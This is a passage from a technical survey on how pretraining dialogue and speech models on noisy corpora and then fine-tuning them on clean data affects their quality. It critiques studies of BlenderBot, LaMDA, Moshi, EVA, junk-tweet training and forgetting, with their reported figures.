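Without the minimum length, the fine-tuned model did no better than Meena, and it did worse against people than the pretrained-only model did with the minimum. Fine-tuning could therefore have seemed useless if tested only with ordinary beam search. Roller and colleagues did not report results for a pretrained-only model with no minimum. Xu and colleagues' results for DialoGPT, which has no second stage on clean dialogue, suggest that longer replies help such models too. Adding a 20-token minimum to DialoGPT's beam search raised its share of wins against the fine-tuned BlenderBot from 24 to 34 percent.

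These percentages are too imprecise to measure the benefit of fine-tuning exactly. The fine-tuned model beat Meena at odds of 3 to 1, and the pretrained-only model beat Meena at odds of about 1.13 to 1. If these odds could be divided, the fine-tuned model should beat the pretrained-only one by 73 to 27, but the direct comparison gave 61 to 39.

The near tie with people is even less reliable. Roller and colleagues warn that it makes the model look far better than it is, because short conversations between strangers stay on easy topics. The judges also saw each conversation separately, so they could not notice how alike the model's conversations were. Over 100 conversations, the fine-tuned model wrote "do you have" 110 times, while people wrote it 6 times in the same number of utterances. The model wrote "have any hobbies" 34 times, and people never did.

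Those questions are typical of crowdworkers whose task is to get to know each other, and fine-tuning on their conversations teaches a model the same habits. Roller and colleagues suspect that ConvAI2 also taught their models to change the subject when a conversation might go deeper. These habits suit a short test conversation that opens with "Hi!"

Models with lower perplexity were not always more engaging. The fine-tuned 9.4-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion-parameter one on all four clean datasets, yet judges preferred the smaller model 56 percent of the time. Roller and colleagues had no explanation for this.

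### Fine-tuning on ratings

BlenderBot's second stage gave the model good conversations to imitate, whereas Google's LaMDA learned mainly from people's ratings of its own replies. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) pretrained models of up to 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words. Half of the data was conversation from public forums, and the rest was web pages, Wikipedia and documents from programming sites. The data included 1.12 billion conversations with 13.4 billion utterances, nearly nine times as many as the comments in BlenderBot's corpus.

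The annotated data was less than 0.001 percent of the size of the pretraining data. For quality, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and five others rated whether each of its replies was sensible, specific or interesting. The paper gives the number of turns as 121,000 in one place and 61,000 in another. For factual accuracy, crowdworkers held another 4,000 conversations with 40,000 turns, looked up the model's claims and corrected its replies. A further 9,000 turns were labeled for correct or incorrect use of the search tool. A separate set of 8,000 conversations covered safety. Fine-tuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips, about 1/600 of the chip-hours used for pretraining.

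The ratings change the system's replies in two ways. First, the model learns to predict the ratings. When someone writes to LaMDA, it drafts several replies, discards any with a poor predicted safety rating and ranks the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

where each *P* is the model's estimate of the probability that raters would approve. It sends the reply with the highest score.

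Second, Thoppilan and colleagues used the same predictions to clean part of the source corpus. They scored 2.5 million turns from the pretraining data, kept the 800,000 that the model rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained it to produce similar replies. Much of LaMDA's clean corpus therefore came from its noisy one.

In the quality test, crowdworkers rated the models' replies to 1,477 short conversations. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed each test. Groundedness covers only replies that make factual claims, and is the percentage whose claims are supported by known sources. "First round" is the model after fine-tuning for quality and safety, before it learned to use a search tool.

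| Measure | 2B, pretrained only | 2B, all fine-tuning | 137B, pretrained only | 137B, first round | 137B, all fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 46.5 | 74.8 | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 10.8 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Grounded | 45.0 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |

The largest gain was in specificity, the measure most sensitive to dull replies. If someone writes "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" makes sense but counts as unspecific, because it would fit almost anything. Sensibleness alone is easy to achieve. Thoppilan and colleagues cite a program that scores 70 percent on sensibleness by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". The pretrained-only LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, scored only 10 points higher.

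As with BlenderBot, fine-tuning improved quality more than increasing the model's size did. Going from 2 to 137 billion parameters without fine-tuning added about 3 points to specificity, while fine-tuning the 137-billion-parameter model added 29. The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model was more sensible, specific and interesting than the 137-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning, but it scored lower on groundedness, probably because a larger model can store more facts.

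Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA to check its facts by searching. The model drafts a reply, writes a search query, reads the result and either searches again or revises the draft. In one example, the draft said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before Gascoigne's first solo exhibition. After searching, the model replaced this with a remark about her work in Japanese flower arrangement and gave a source. But search accounts for only part of the gain in groundedness. The first round of fine-tuning raised it by 10 points without a search tool, and the second round added about 5.

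This experiment cannot separate the effect of better training from that of better selection. The pretrained-only model also drafted 16 replies, but it chose among them by probability and length rather than by predicted ratings. The experiments with dull replies showed that a pretrained model can often produce good replies but ranks them too low. Some of LaMDA's improvement must therefore come from ranking good replies higher, and Thoppilan and colleagues do not report how much remains without ranking by predicted ratings.

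The test also favours the method because LaMDA selects replies that are predicted to be rated sensible, specific and interesting, and the raters then judge them on the same three criteria. The test conversations were new, however. Those for the quality test came from earlier work on Meena, and those for the groundedness test came from Wizard of Wikipedia, which was not among the annotated sets.

In a second experiment, Thoppilan and colleagues asked the models to play either Mount Everest, teaching people about itself, or a service that recommends music. The pretrained-only models stayed in character in about 85 percent of their replies, and the fine-tuned models in about 90 percent. The difference in helpfulness, meaning how often replies were both correct and useful, was much larger.

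| Role | Helpful, pretrained only | Helpful, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | 18% | 65% |
| Music service | 31% | 57% |

When someone asked the pretrained-only model, playing Mount Everest, how tall it was, it replied that it was the highest peak on Earth and that the person was probably not worthy of further details. The fine-tuned model gave the height. A forum user might plausibly write the first reply as a joke, and pretraining trains the model to produce replies like that. The percentages are rough because they come from only 600 turns across both roles and both versions of the model, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

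### Speech models: from mixed audio to separate channels

Speech models have used the same two kinds of data for a slightly different reason. A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. To learn this, it needs recordings with each speaker on a separate channel, so that it can take one speaker's part while hearing the other, but most online audio mixes all the voices into one channel.

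Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, was an early full-duplex model. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes it as handling three streams in 80-millisecond steps: the user's audio, its own audio, and the text of what it is saying. The streams have no marked turns. While the user speaks, Moshi's own audio is usually near-silent, but it can start talking at any step.

Défossez and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, began with a language model trained on text and then trained it on audio in four stages.

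| Stage | Audio | How speakers are separated | Starting learning rate of the main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 million hours, mostly English speech | Not at all | 0.00003 |
| Simulated channels | The same recordings | Software estimates who is speaking when | 0.000003 |
| Real two-channel calls | 2,000 hours of telephone conversation | One channel per caller | 0.000002 |
| Assistant training | Over 20,000 hours of synthetic speech | The speech synthesiser produces two channels | 0.000002 |

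To simulate separate channels, software detected when one randomly chosen speaker in each recording was talking. That audio went into one channel, and everything else went into the other. This gives the model some practice with two streams, but unlike in a real conversation, two people never talk at once, and each channel is perfectly silent when its speaker is not talking. Every simulated example has these faults, so millions more hours would not correct them.

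The real calls come from Fisher, a collection in which randomly paired strangers discuss a set topic by telephone. Défossez and colleagues trained Moshi on them for 10,000 updates, each on 40 minutes of audio, or a little over three passes through the collection. In the last stage, they trained Moshi to be an assistant, using conversations that a language model wrote and a speech synthesiser read aloud, always with the same actor's voice for Moshi. They had trained the synthesiser on another 170 hours of two-channel conversation, which influenced Moshi only through the synthetic speech.

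Moshi learned to produce overlapping speech. Défossez and colleagues gave it 10-second openings from Fisher calls and had it continue both sides. The two voices overlapped for 4.1 seconds per minute at the most random of three settings and 1.2 at the least random, compared with 3.3 in the real calls. Since the simulated channels contain no overlap, the model probably learned it from the real calls or the synthetic conversations.

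The same test shows that perplexity can be misleading. Défossez and colleagues used DialoGPT, which was trained on Reddit, to score transcripts of the conversations. At the least random setting, Moshi's transcripts scored better than those of the real calls, with a perplexity of 41.9 compared with 59.6. They attribute this to Moshi's training data being closer to DialoGPT's than telephone calls are.

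Moshi's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams that test general knowledge, barely changed over the last three training stages, from 49.8 percent after pretraining to 49.7 percent at the end. Its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a spoken story rose from 60.8 to 62.7 percent, but its accuracy at telling real spoken words from invented ones fell from 72.6 to 63.0 percent. Défossez and colleagues suspect that the uneven quality of the fine-tuning data and the noise and echo they added to the user's channel caused this drop. These scores combine the effects of all three stages, so they don't isolate the contribution of the 2,000 hours of real calls.

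Ohashi, Iizuka and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System*, repeated the procedure on a smaller scale. They started from the English Moshi, replaced its text vocabulary with a Japanese one and made one training pass over about 60,000 hours of Japanese conversation from YouTube and podcasts. This audio mixed the speakers together, so they separated them with software, as Défossez and colleagues had. They then fine-tuned the model on 344 hours of recordings with one channel per speaker, including video calls between travel agents and customers, casual conversations, consultations and telephone calls.

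Pretraining took 36 hours on 128 processors, and fine-tuning took 2 hours on 16. The main network's learning rate fell from 0.00003 in pretraining to 0.000002 in fine-tuning. Ohashi and colleagues called the result J-Moshi. They also made an extended version by adding 602 hours of synthetic conversation to the fine-tuning data. To create this data, they had a language model reword 43,739 typed conversations to sound spoken, then synthesised each one ten times and kept the version that speech recognition software transcribed most accurately.

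In the test, each model received 10 seconds of audio from a real conversation and generated both sides for another 20 seconds. Crowdworkers rated the continuations from 1 to 5.

| Audio | Naturalness | Meaningfulness |
|---|---|---|
| dGSLM, an earlier full-duplex model | 2.44 | 1.76 |
| J-Moshi | 2.67 | 2.19 |
| J-Moshi with synthetic conversations | 2.66 | 2.30 |
| Real conversation | 4.46 | 4.45 |

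J-Moshi did better than dGSLM, but the comparison doesn't show whether training in two stages helps, because Ohashi and colleagues trained both models on the same two collections in the same order. They also did not test versions of J-Moshi trained without the mixed audio or without the two-channel recordings. The difference between the models comes from J-Moshi's design and from its starting point, an English model that already had extensive training.

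Adding synthetic speech was the only change to the training data that was tested, and its benefit is doubtful. Meaningfulness rose by 0.11, but each score has a margin of error of about 0.12. Naturalness did not improve. Overlapping speech fell from 5.0 to 4.2 seconds per minute, further from the 8.1 seconds in real Japanese conversations, probably because the synthetic conversations began as typed messages, in which nobody can interrupt.

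The test recordings again came from the same collections as the fine-tuning data. *TurnGuide* (2025) treats this kind of match as a reason not to compare models directly. It excludes Moshi itself from its comparison, partly because Moshi's last stage did not use Fisher. Instead, it trains another speech model, GLM-4-Voice, on Fisher using Moshi's training strategy.

Moshi remains a common starting point for full-duplex models. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), which tests such models in English and Japanese, includes several based on Moshi. J-Moshi and LLM-jp-Moshi are versions fine-tuned on different sets of Japanese conversations, and PersonaPlex uses Moshi's design but lets the user choose its voice and role. Two newer versions, Moshi-RL and PersonaPlex-RL, add reinforcement learning to improve how the models interact in conversation. Other systems avoid retraining the language model on speech.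 Freeze-Omni, for example, connects speech components to a text model whose weights stay fixed.

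## Whether damage from noise survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning seems to repair only some of the damage that noise does in pretraining. The best evidence comes from models trained on tweets rather than from dialogue models. For dialogue, researchers have shown that pretraining on a cleaner source corpus gives a better model before fine-tuning, but they have not checked whether the advantage lasts when both models get the same fine-tuning.

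### The experiment that would settle it

BlenderBot had no counterpart pretrained on an equal amount of clean data. With such a pair, researchers could test both models before and after the same fine-tuning. If *G* is the clean model's lead over the noisy one, the share of the damage that fine-tuning repairs is

$$R = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises the noisy model's score from 60 to 83 and the clean model's from 80 to 88. The clean model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 5, so fine-tuning has repaired three-quarters of the damage (*R* = 0.75). The noisy model's own gain of 23 points overstates the repair, because the clean model also gained 8. That kind of gain is the only figure available for BlenderBot and LaMDA. *R* is negative if fine-tuning helps the clean model more than the noisy one.

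Nobody has a clean corpus the size of Reddit, but researchers could test the effect of noise on a smaller scale. They could add noise to a clean corpus, as Khayrallah and Koehn did for translation, or filter a noisy corpus and compare the result with a random sample of equal size. Testing several noise levels would show whether the damage builds up steadily or appears only when nearly all the data is noise.

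### Filtering dialogue pairs

Filtering studies come close to the first half of this experiment. Akama and colleagues built a filter to find mispaired replies in subtitles, using two scores. Connectivity measures whether the message and reply contain phrases that typically go together, such as "why" and "because":

$$S_C(x,y) = \sum_{(f,e)} \max(\text{nPMI}(f,e),\,0)\cdot\frac{|f|}{|x|}\cdot\frac{|e|}{|y|}$$

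The sum covers every known phrase pair with *f* in the message *x* and *e* in the reply *y*, and the bars denote length in words. Normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI) is 0 for phrases that occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 for phrases that never occur apart. If "why" and "because" had an nPMI of 0.4, they would add 0.4 × 1/6 × 1/4, or about 0.017, to the score of a six-word question with a four-word answer. Akama and colleagues extracted 68,891 phrase pairs from the subtitles with machine translation software.

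Relatedness measures whether the two lines share a topic. It represents each line as a vector, a weighted average of the vectors for its words, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to 0:

$$S_R(x,y) = \max(\cos(v(x), v(y)),\,0)$$

The filter divides each of a pair's two scores by that score's average over the corpus and adds the results, so an average pair scores 2. "But what do you want me to do?" followed by "We want you to kick her off the team" scores 11.72. A pair in which "Gosh, it's really cold!" follows a question about anarchy and passion scores 0.32, and human raters found it nonsensical.

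The filter agrees only loosely with human judgment. On 200 rated pairs, the rank correlation was 0.38, and 27 of the 77 pairs that people rated as good fell in the bottom half of the filter's scores. In some of these, the two lines shared no phrase or topic, but the raters could imagine a scene in which the reply made sense.

Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, went after dull replies instead. They scored each message *s* by the entropy of the replies *t* that follow it in the corpus:

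$$H(s) = -\sum_{t} p(t \mid s)\log_2 p(t \mid s)$$

A message that always gets the same reply has an entropy of 0, and one that appears four times with four different replies has an entropy of 2. Replies are scored the same way, by the variety of messages before them, so "I don't know" has a high entropy. Another version of the method grouped similar lines, so that "hi nancy, how are you doing" and "hi bob, how are you doing" counted as one message.

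Csaky and colleagues ran their main test on DailyDialog, a manually collected set of 90,000 utterances. About 87 percent of the utterances had an entropy of 0. Removing every pair in which the message or the reply had an entropy above 1 cut the data by 12.2 percent. Training on the filtered data led to more diverse replies, but they used only automatic measures and left human evaluation for later.

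This filter targets the second cause of dull replies, the many good ways to answer one message, more than it targets noise. "What did you do today?" has high entropy because people do different things, and their answers are fine. Removing such pairs makes the data easier to fit.

Akama and colleagues compared the filters on 79.4 million subtitle pairs. They used each filter to discard about half the pairs, trained a model on the rest, and had people rate the model's replies to 100 messages.

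| Training data | Acceptable replies | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| All 79.4 million pairs | 62% | 238 |
| Best 40 million by connectivity and relatedness | 85% | 853 |
| Best 40 million by a filter made for translation | 68% | 478 |
| 40 million with the lowest message entropy | 75% | 329 |
| 40 million with the lowest reply entropy | 35% | 591 |

Filtering by connectivity and relatedness cut the share of unacceptable replies from 38 to 15 percent, even though it halved the training data. On a Japanese corpus of 1.9 million pairs, removing only a tenth of the pairs raised the share of acceptable replies from 61 to 73 percent. The poor result for reply entropy is not an entirely fair test of Csaky and colleagues' method, because they used that measure to remove about 7 percent of DailyDialog, not half.

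*Identifying Untrustworthy Samples* (2021) also reports that filtering helped four kinds of dialogue model on both subtitles and DailyDialog, and suggests that subtitles gained more because they contain more bad pairs. *Stop Filtering* (2022) argues against discarding any pairs. The 27 good pairs in the bottom half of Akama and colleagues' sample partly support that argument, though a corpus this large can probably do without such pairs.

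The subtitle experiment has only one training stage, so it measures the damage before fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether the 23-point difference would shrink to almost nothing after a few passes over a clean corpus. Adding a fine-tuning stage would have taken little extra work, so its omission is unfortunate.

### EVA and EVA2.0

Two Chinese chatbots offer a comparison at a much larger scale. *EVA* (2021) describes a model with 2.8 billion parameters, pretrained on 1.4 billion conversations, or 181 gigabytes of text. In *EVA2.0*, Gu, Wen and colleagues (2022) found that many replies in that corpus did not fit their context. They built a smaller corpus by dropping unsuitable collections such as customer service chats, keeping at most 1,000 replies to any one post, and scoring every conversation. The score was mostly a classifier's estimate of whether the reply suited the context, with small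 weights for word overlap and fluency.

The filtered data contained 0.4 billion conversations, or 60 gigabytes. Average relevance rose from 55.2 to 93.8, but that increase means little by itself because the filter selected for relevance. The table compares the finished models. F1 measures word overlap with human replies on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | EVA, 2.8B | EVA2.0, 300M | EVA2.0, 2.8B |
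|---|---|---|---|
| F1, single-turn test | 13.1 | 16.2 | 17.0 |
| F1, multi-turn test | 15.3 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Sensible replies, human ratings | 68% | not rated | 76% |
| Specific replies, human ratings | 60% | not rated | 70% |

A model with about a ninth of the parameters and a third of the data matched or beat the original on F1. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that careful data cleaning helps.

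The comparison is much weaker than it looks, because Gu and colleagues also changed how the model chooses its replies. EVA picked words at random from the more probable options, while EVA2.0 used a form of beam search with penalties for short and repetitive replies. When Gu and colleagues tried random sampling with the large EVA2.0 model, its F1 fell to 12.2 and 12.5, below the original EVA, and people found only 60 percent of its replies sensible. The sampling settings probably differed, since EVA2.0's sampled replies were far more varied than EVA's. Still, changing the decoding method moved the scores by as much as the full difference between the two systems.

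The new corpus also included novels, subtitles and some crowdsourced dialogues that the old one lacked, and the network design changed slightly. Discarding most of the old corpus seems to have done no serious harm. How much it helped is unclear, and without fine-tuning on clean dialogue, the comparison cannot show whether any benefit would last.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) came closest to the full test in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They took four models that already followed instructions and trained them further on junk tweets, a control set of tweets, or a mixture of the two. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on requests and answers.

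They defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement measure, junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the quality measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled tweets as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasting about holidays. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76 percent of the time. Each set held 1.22 million tokens, and the models made three passes over it. The instruction tuning then used 5,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset.

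The main tests were ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. The ARC-Challenge prompts included an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives scores after instruction tuning for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters.

| Share of junk | ARC, engagement junk | ARC, quality junk | RULER, engagement junk | RULER, quality junk |
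|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.2 |

These figures are from a revised version of the paper. An earlier version gave the engagement series on ARC as 74.9, 73.4, 68.2, 67.2 and 57.2.

With engagement junk, the ARC score fell each time the share of junk rose, and most of the fall came after junk passed half of the mixture. Quality junk did not visibly lower the score until no control tweets remained. Even one good tweet in five was apparently enough to protect the model. This matters for dialogue because no source corpus consists of junk alone.

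The damage to ARC scores was smaller for the other three models. The next table shows how many points higher the control model scored than the model trained entirely on engagement junk.

| Model | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.7 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.9 | 0.8 |

The effect has the same direction in every model, but reasoning suffers most in Llama 3 8B, the model used for most of the paper's detailed results. Xing and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge when answering without step-by-step reasoning. They compared it only with the original model, so some of that loss may come from further training of any kind.

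They also tested safety and personality. Llama's score for going along with harmful requests, on a 100-point scale, was 88.8 after engagement junk and 68.0 after control tweets. Its score for psychopathy on a personality questionnaire rose from 39.7 to 75.7, but it was only 29.4 when half the data was junk, and Qwen2.5 7B's score stayed below 3 throughout. The personality results are too inconsistent to support strong conclusions.

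### How much the instruction tuning repaired

For Llama 3 8B, Xing and colleagues also tested the models before instruction tuning, so *R* can be calculated. These scores come from separate runs without step-by-step reasoning on ARC.

| Test | Control lead before tuning | Control lead after tuning | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5.2 | 7.1 | −36% |
| ARC-Easy | 6.3 | 7.2 | −15% |
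| RULER | 51.1 | 19.2 | 62% |

Instruction tuning repaired over half of the damage on long texts (RULER) and none of it on science questions (ARC-Challenge). The negative values on ARC-Challenge may be chance, because it has only 1,172 questions and a difference of a couple of points is within sampling error. Xing and colleagues suggest that RULER depends mainly on following instructions and looking things up, which are close to what instruction tuning teaches. If so, fine-tuning repairs the skills that its own data exercises, and would improve a chatbot's manners more than skills its clean data doesn't cover.

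The researchers then tried to undo more of the damage by raising the number of instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which contain 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired model was still 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge with reasoning, 9 points below on RULER and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. Training on up to 1.2 million tokens of control tweets before instruction tuning helped less than adding instruction examples.

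Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. Their comparison overstates it because it compares the repaired model with one never trained on tweets. The right comparison would be a control model trained on the same 50,000 examples. After training on the standard 5,000, the control model scored 5.1 points below the original on ARC-Challenge with reasoning. Alpaca is also a small and fairly old collection, and a better one might repair more of the damage.

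Some of the damage looks more like a tendency to skip reasoning than a loss of ability. On ARC-Challenge, 74.8 percent of the junk-trained Llama's wrong answers contained no reasoning. In the main experiment, the control model led by 14.9 points with step-by-step reasoning but only 4.6 without it. When Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini criticise the junk-trained model's answers, the model skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original after six rounds. But it made more errors when it had to criticise its own answers. GPT-4o-mini also supplied facts and logic, so this experiment cannot show that the ability was intact all along.

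### What the tweets say about dialogue

The most useful part of the revised paper is its two extra controls, in which Xing and colleagues trained Llama on the same number of tokens from either C4, a filtered collection of web pages, or random tweets.

| Extra training text | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long tweets with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 |
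| Web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 |

On the reasoning test, random tweets did no more harm than ordinary web pages. About half of the 20-point drop after training on short, viral tweets could therefore come from training a finished model on more raw text and then tuning it only lightly. On long texts, random tweets did more harm than web pages, by 14 points. A scraped corpus is more like the random tweets than the short, viral ones, so these two results are probably the better guide to the effects of ordinary scraping.

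It is not obvious why the viral tweets are so harmful. Choosing junk by popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points relative to its own control, and choosing by length alone lowered it by 10. Repetition doesn't explain the harm, because the control tweets contained more duplicates than the junk. The junk was angrier and more negative, but Xing and colleagues do not claim that this caused the decline.

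This experiment differs in three large ways from the training of a chatbot such as BlenderBot. The tweets are single posts, so there are no contexts or mispaired replies. Xing and colleagues warn against extending the result to Reddit, where threads contain longer arguments and explanations. The order of training also differs, since BlenderBot's network learned from noisy text first and clean text last. Llama had already learned to reason and follow instructions before it was trained on the junk, so the junk could overwrite those abilities.

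The amounts of data differ even more. BlenderBot's pretraining covered about 100 billion reply tokens, while Llama lost 20 points after three passes over 1.22 million tokens. So little data can have such a large effect only because it comes late in training, and the clean data used to fine-tune a dialogue model has the same advantage. The experiment is therefore some evidence that late training has a large effect in general, as well as that damage from noise persists.

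The learning rate matters too. At a tenth of the original rate, the control model's lead over the junk-trained model on RULER fell from 18.7 points to 4.3. Its lead on ARC-Challenge without reasoning barely changed, from 4.6 to 4.1, though both models scored higher. At ten times the original rate, the junk-trained model scored 25.2 on ARC-Challenge, about what guessing among four answers would give.

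Later work has used the same set-up without testing again whether the damage survives fine-tuning. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) mixes 5,000 good samples with 45,000 junk ones and tests whether a selection method can find the good ones. Of the 5,000 samples its method picked, 87.6 percent were good, compared with 65.1 percent for a rival method. Training on them gave much lower perplexity on clean text. This supports filtering but doesn't show whether fine-tuning could have achieved the same result.

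### Leaked test questions as a substitute for noise

The study closest to the ideal design concerns a different kind of bad data. When test questions leak into the pretraining data, a model's scores rise without any real improvement. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) further trained four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, each on 25 billion tokens. One version of the data had five copies of some mathematics and programming test questions in its first 2 billion tokens, and the other had none. They then gave the contaminated and clean models the same uncontaminated second stage, either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and measured the difference between them before and after it.

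The false advantage from contamination faded during pretraining, and after 25 billion tokens it could be close to zero. This suggests that noise early in a long first stage matters less than noise near its end. Kocyigit and Yildirim still recommend checking for contamination again after the second stage. In their experiments, reinforcement learning could reduce the false advantage but did not reliably remove it.

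*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) finds that fresh pretraining data dilutes leaked test questions. Fine-tuning on the mathematics training set made the test loss better or worse depending on how much test data had leaked. The contaminated models learned to solve new problems but forgot some of the answers they had memorised, and for small models the forgetting outweighed the learning. The effect of the same fine-tuning thus depends on the pretraining data, so fine-tuning that repairs a given share of the damage at one noise level may repair a different share at another.

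Leaked answers are a poor analogy for conversational noise, because a model memorises them as specific strings, while hostility or dullness is a tendency spread over millions of replies. Later data should dilute noise much less effectively when the noise runs through the whole corpus, since that data contains more of it.

The weights of released models provide some evidence about unwanted text of that sort. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares the matrix that turns a network's final state into a score for each token before and after instruction tuning. Groups of unwanted tokens that stand out in the matrix after pretraining are still there after tuning. The paper explains this partly by citing earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 percent of a model's parameters. However, the comparison doesn't include a model pretrained without the unwanted text,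 and a pattern can remain in the weights without appearing in the model's replies.

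## What a short second stage overwrites and what it leaves in place

Fine-tuning on a small clean corpus can make a model forget useful things while leaving its bad habits in place. Both happen because the training loss covers only the conversations in the clean corpus. Updates that improve the model's predictions on those conversations also change weights that hold other knowledge, and the loss does not rise when that knowledge is lost. If the clean corpus contains no insults, it also has no examples of how to answer one, so the model may keep whatever response it learned from the pretraining corpus.

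### What a news-trained chatbot forgot

He, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, pretrained a transformer on 100 million sentences of news, training it to produce each sentence from the ones before. After 20 passes, they fine-tuned it separately on DailyDialog (1.3 million words), Switchboard (1.2 million words of telephone calls) and Cornell Movie (4.5 million words of film scripts). An earlier version, *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in the Pretrain-Finetuning of Dialogue Response Models* (2019), also reports human ratings of single replies. Raters scored fluency, consistency and engagingness from 1 to 9, and the table shows the average for DailyDialog.

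| Training | Perplexity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog only, from scratch | 24.83 | 6.323 |
| News, then DailyDialog | 11.54 | 6.515 |
| The same, with a penalty on moving the weights | 11.19 | 6.553 |
| The same, with replayed news ("mix-review") | 11.07 | 6.577 |
| Real human replies | – | 6.816 |

Pretraining more than halved perplexity but closed only about 40 percent of the gap in ratings between the model trained from scratch and real people. Replaying news during fine-tuning raised the rating by 0.06, about the margin of error on each rating. But single replies to everyday messages are a poor test of forgetting, because they seldom require anything the model learned from the news.

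He et al. therefore tested the models on 365 topics that trended on Google in 2016, such as the film *Deadpool*. They prompted each model with lines like "please tell me about" followed by the topic, and scored its answers by their overlap with a short reference description. The scores below are useful only for comparing the models.

| Training | DailyDialog | Switchboard | Cornell Movie |
|---|---|---|---|
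| Dialogue only, from scratch | 0.124 | 0.032 | 0.081 |
| News, then dialogue | 0.162 | 0.187 | 0.207 |
| With the weight penalty | 0.226 | 0.203 | 0.285 |
| With replayed news | 0.261 | 0.223 | 0.396 |

With conversational prompts, the pretrained model scored 0.245, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered that score by 16 to 34 percent, depending on the dialogue set. He and colleagues overstate the forgetting because they measure the drop from 0.347, which the pretrained model scored with news-style prompts, whereas the fine-tuned models got conversational ones. On DailyDialog and Cornell Movie, the model with replayed news did better than the pretrained model had, so replay probably taught it to bring news into a conversation, as well as helping it remember the news. With news-style prompts, replay raised the Cornell Movie model's score only from 0.207 to 0.212, which is odd for a method meant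 to preserve what the model learned from news.

The sample answers show the difference clearly, although He and colleagues picked the most relevant of 30 for each model. Asked about *Deadpool*, the ordinarily fine-tuned model said it was a popular movie, while the model with replay named its star, Ryan Reynolds. People who held eight-turn conversations about the trending topics also gave the model with replay higher average ratings for knowledge (3.40 versus 2.82) and engagingness (4.27 versus 3.84). Both differences were far larger than the margin of error.

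Fine-tuning also made the model less sensitive to the conversation so far. When He and colleagues deleted 30 percent of the words in the context, the pretrained model's perplexity rose by 105 percent. After ordinary fine-tuning, the rise was 64 percent on DailyDialog and 21 percent on Switchboard. After fine-tuning with replay, it was 108 percent and 30 percent, respectively. He and colleagues report only one figure for the pretrained model, presumably measured on news, so part of the drop in sensitivity may come from the difference between news and small talk.

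These findings apply to Reddit or subtitles only by analogy. News articles are much further from DailyDialog than Reddit threads are, so a model pretrained on Reddit may need to change less and may forget less. It could also forget different things, such as slang, hobbies and practical advice.

### Replay and the weight penalty

Mix-review, the replay method in these experiments, adds a random sample of the source corpus to every pass over the clean one. The loss becomes

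$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix-review}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tune}}(\text{clean corpus}) + r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretrain}}(\text{source corpus})$$

where *r* is the mix ratio, the number of replayed utterances per clean utterance. After each pass, *r* shrinks by a decay factor. With 100,000 clean utterances, a starting ratio of 4 and a decay of 0.9, the model sees 400,000 replayed utterances in the first pass, 360,000 in the second and 324,000 in the third. Over three passes, that makes 1,084,000 replayed utterances against 300,000 clean ones.

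Clean dialogue thus makes up less than half of the fine-tuning data, yet the model predicts it better than it does without replay. Extra training on news probably does not explain the improvement, since the DailyDialog run replayed only 2 percent of the news corpus. He et al. credit regularisation, meaning that the replayed text keeps the model from memorising a small dataset.

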